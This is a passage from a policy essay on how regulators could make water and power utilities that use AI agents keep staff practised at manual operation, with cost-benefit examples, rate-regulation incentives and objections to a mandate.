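| NRC licensing | Reactor operators | Regular shifts and yearly operating tests | Not by name, but it includes failed automation |

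Even the nuclear rules weren't written with AI agents in mind. A training simulator has to match the real control room, so if a plant installed an AI adviser, the simulator would presumably get one too. Operators could then pass every test with its help unless the examiner switched it off. Requiring examiners to do so would be a small change, because the examiners, simulators and test days already exist.

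Copying the whole nuclear system to water works would be much harder, because a reactor's owner can pay for a full-size simulator and a training department, while a small town may have three operators. A cheaper precedent is NERC's EOP-005, the grid standard on restoring power after a blackout, which requires at least two hours of training every two years for field workers who would have to do unusual switching tasks. That is little practice, but it shows that a regulator can require training for work that people hardly ever do.

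### A saving every year, a benefit once in twenty

Without a rule requiring standby skill, the owner decides whether to pay for it, and a sensible owner might decide not to. Suppose a water company has 20 operators who each cost $100,000 a year, and an agent lets it cut five posts, saving $500,000 a year. Keeping two of the five would give the crews time to practise and some people in reserve, but it would cost $200,000 a year.

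The company loses its agent during a serious fault once in 20 years on average. A practised staff restores the supply sooner and prevents $6 million of losses, $1 million to the company and $5 million to its customers.

| | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the two posts | $200,000 |
| Losses avoided by the company | $50,000 |
| Losses avoided by its customers | $250,000 |

The two posts cost $200,000 a year and prevent $300,000 of losses a year for the company and its customers together, so they are worth having overall. But the company alone loses $150,000 a year on them. It would break even only if such a fault happened about once every five years, while once every 30 years would be enough for the company and its customers together.

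The temptation is stronger because such a fault will probably come after the manager has left. A manager who stays for five years has about a 77% chance of seeing none, and cutting both posts would save $1 million in that time. Competent people can therefore make this choice repeatedly and have good results to show each time.

The result depends on the assumed losses. If practice prevented only $3 million in losses, the two posts would cost more than they saved, and the company would be right to cut them. This may be true of a plant with a full reservoir and a dependable second system.

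### How price regulation changes the choice

Many utilities are monopolies whose prices a regulator sets. In the common American method, the regulator estimates how much revenue the company needs each year:

R = O + D + T + r × B

Here O is operating costs such as wages, D is depreciation, T is taxes, B is the value of the company's investments that it has not yet recovered, and r is the rate of return the regulator allows on B. The company recovers its operating costs but earns a profit only on B.

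Suppose the water company spends $1 million on computers and software to run its agent on site, and the regulator counts them as an investment with a return of 9%. The company earns about $90,000 in the first year. If it spends $1 million on training instead, it earns no return. The economists Averch and Johnson described this bias towards capital spending in 1962. A training simulator also counts as an investment, so the same rules could make an owner more willing to buy one than to give staff the hours to use it.

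The time between price reviews also gives companies a reason to cut standby posts. If the regulator set prices when the company had 20 operators, and the company now runs with 15, it keeps the $500,000 a year it saves until the next review. Over three years that comes to $1.5 million, and each standby post it keeps reduces those savings. At the review, the regulator sees that 15 people have run the plant without trouble. A company that kept 17 has to explain why customers should pay for two people who are not needed on an ordinary day, and consumer groups have good reason to question it. If the regulator refuses, shareholders bear the cost.

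Rewards for reliability may give electricity companies less reason to maintain standby skill than they seem to. US regulators often judge a company by the average minutes of interruption per customer, and commonly leave out "major event days", when a severe storm or similar event overwhelms the system. This is fair because the company can't control the weather, but it is also more likely to lose its AI agent on those days and need people who can manage without one.

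A regulator could instead pay for standby skill separately. The $200,000 would come to $4 a year for each of 50,000 customers. To keep the company from collecting the money and only holding a yearly meeting, the regulator could require it to return whatever it didn't spend on practice, and make part of the payment depend on the result of a drill.

Electricity grid operators already pay for a rarely used ability in a similar way. After a complete blackout, most large power stations can't restart without electricity from outside. Operators pay some of those that can, known as black-start units, and EOP-005 requires each to be tested at least every three years. Customers pay for these units through their bills whether or not a blackout ever happens. A crew's skill changes as people join and leave, so testing a crew is less exact than testing a generator and would need to happen more often.

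Making the company compensate customers for long interruptions would also bring its interests closer to theirs. In the example, a $5 million payment after the fault would make the two posts worth keeping. Compensation works less well for the many waterworks that towns own, because they have no shareholders to pay it, so residents would end up compensating themselves. A state grant or a training crew shared by ten towns would suit these towns better, although all ten might need the crew at once if they use the same agent.

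### Objections to a new mandate

Water utilities have already resisted one mandate successfully. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association joined them. They argued that the agency had imposed a new requirement without the proper legal process and that customers of small systems would pay for it. A court suspended the policy in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

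The American Water Works Association supported some binding rules. It wanted a body in which the industry would write cyber security standards under federal oversight, much as NERC does for the grid. Such a body would include people who know which tasks operators can do by hand. It would also let the companies that pay for manual practice help decide how much to require.

Cost is a stronger objection for small utilities than for large ones. A yearly drill and its paperwork might take 60 hours of staff time, which is three hours each for 20 operators but half a working week each for three. Small utilities may also need agents most, because they can't fill their vacancies. If the rule made agents too expensive for them, their towns could end up with neither an agent nor a skilled operator.

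Owners can also object that a rule would reward records rather than ability. PER-005 lets an organisation verify a task once, and an operator can later lose the skill but keep the certificate. A new rule on manual operation could easily produce a signed training sheet for every operator without improving how they respond to a false pressure reading. A rule that required a result, such as stable pressure within a set time and without the agent, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. It would also let an owner use a second automatic system where people are too slow.

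Another objection is that rules will be out of date by the time they take effect. The new version of CIP-010 isn't expected to become mandatory until 2028, and Europe postponed its requirements partly because the standards weren't finished. A rule that named particular models or software designs would age badly, but regulators could instead require that a crew be able to start the pump, which will probably outlast several generations of agents.

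Regulators also have very little evidence for a mandate, because nobody has measured how quickly plant staff lose skill when they work alongside an AI agent. New York could start collecting this evidence by asking in its twice-yearly reports when staff last did the work without the AI system and how long it took them. Utilities that practise could answer in a few minutes. After several years, the commission would have enough answers to judge whether a mandate was worth its cost.
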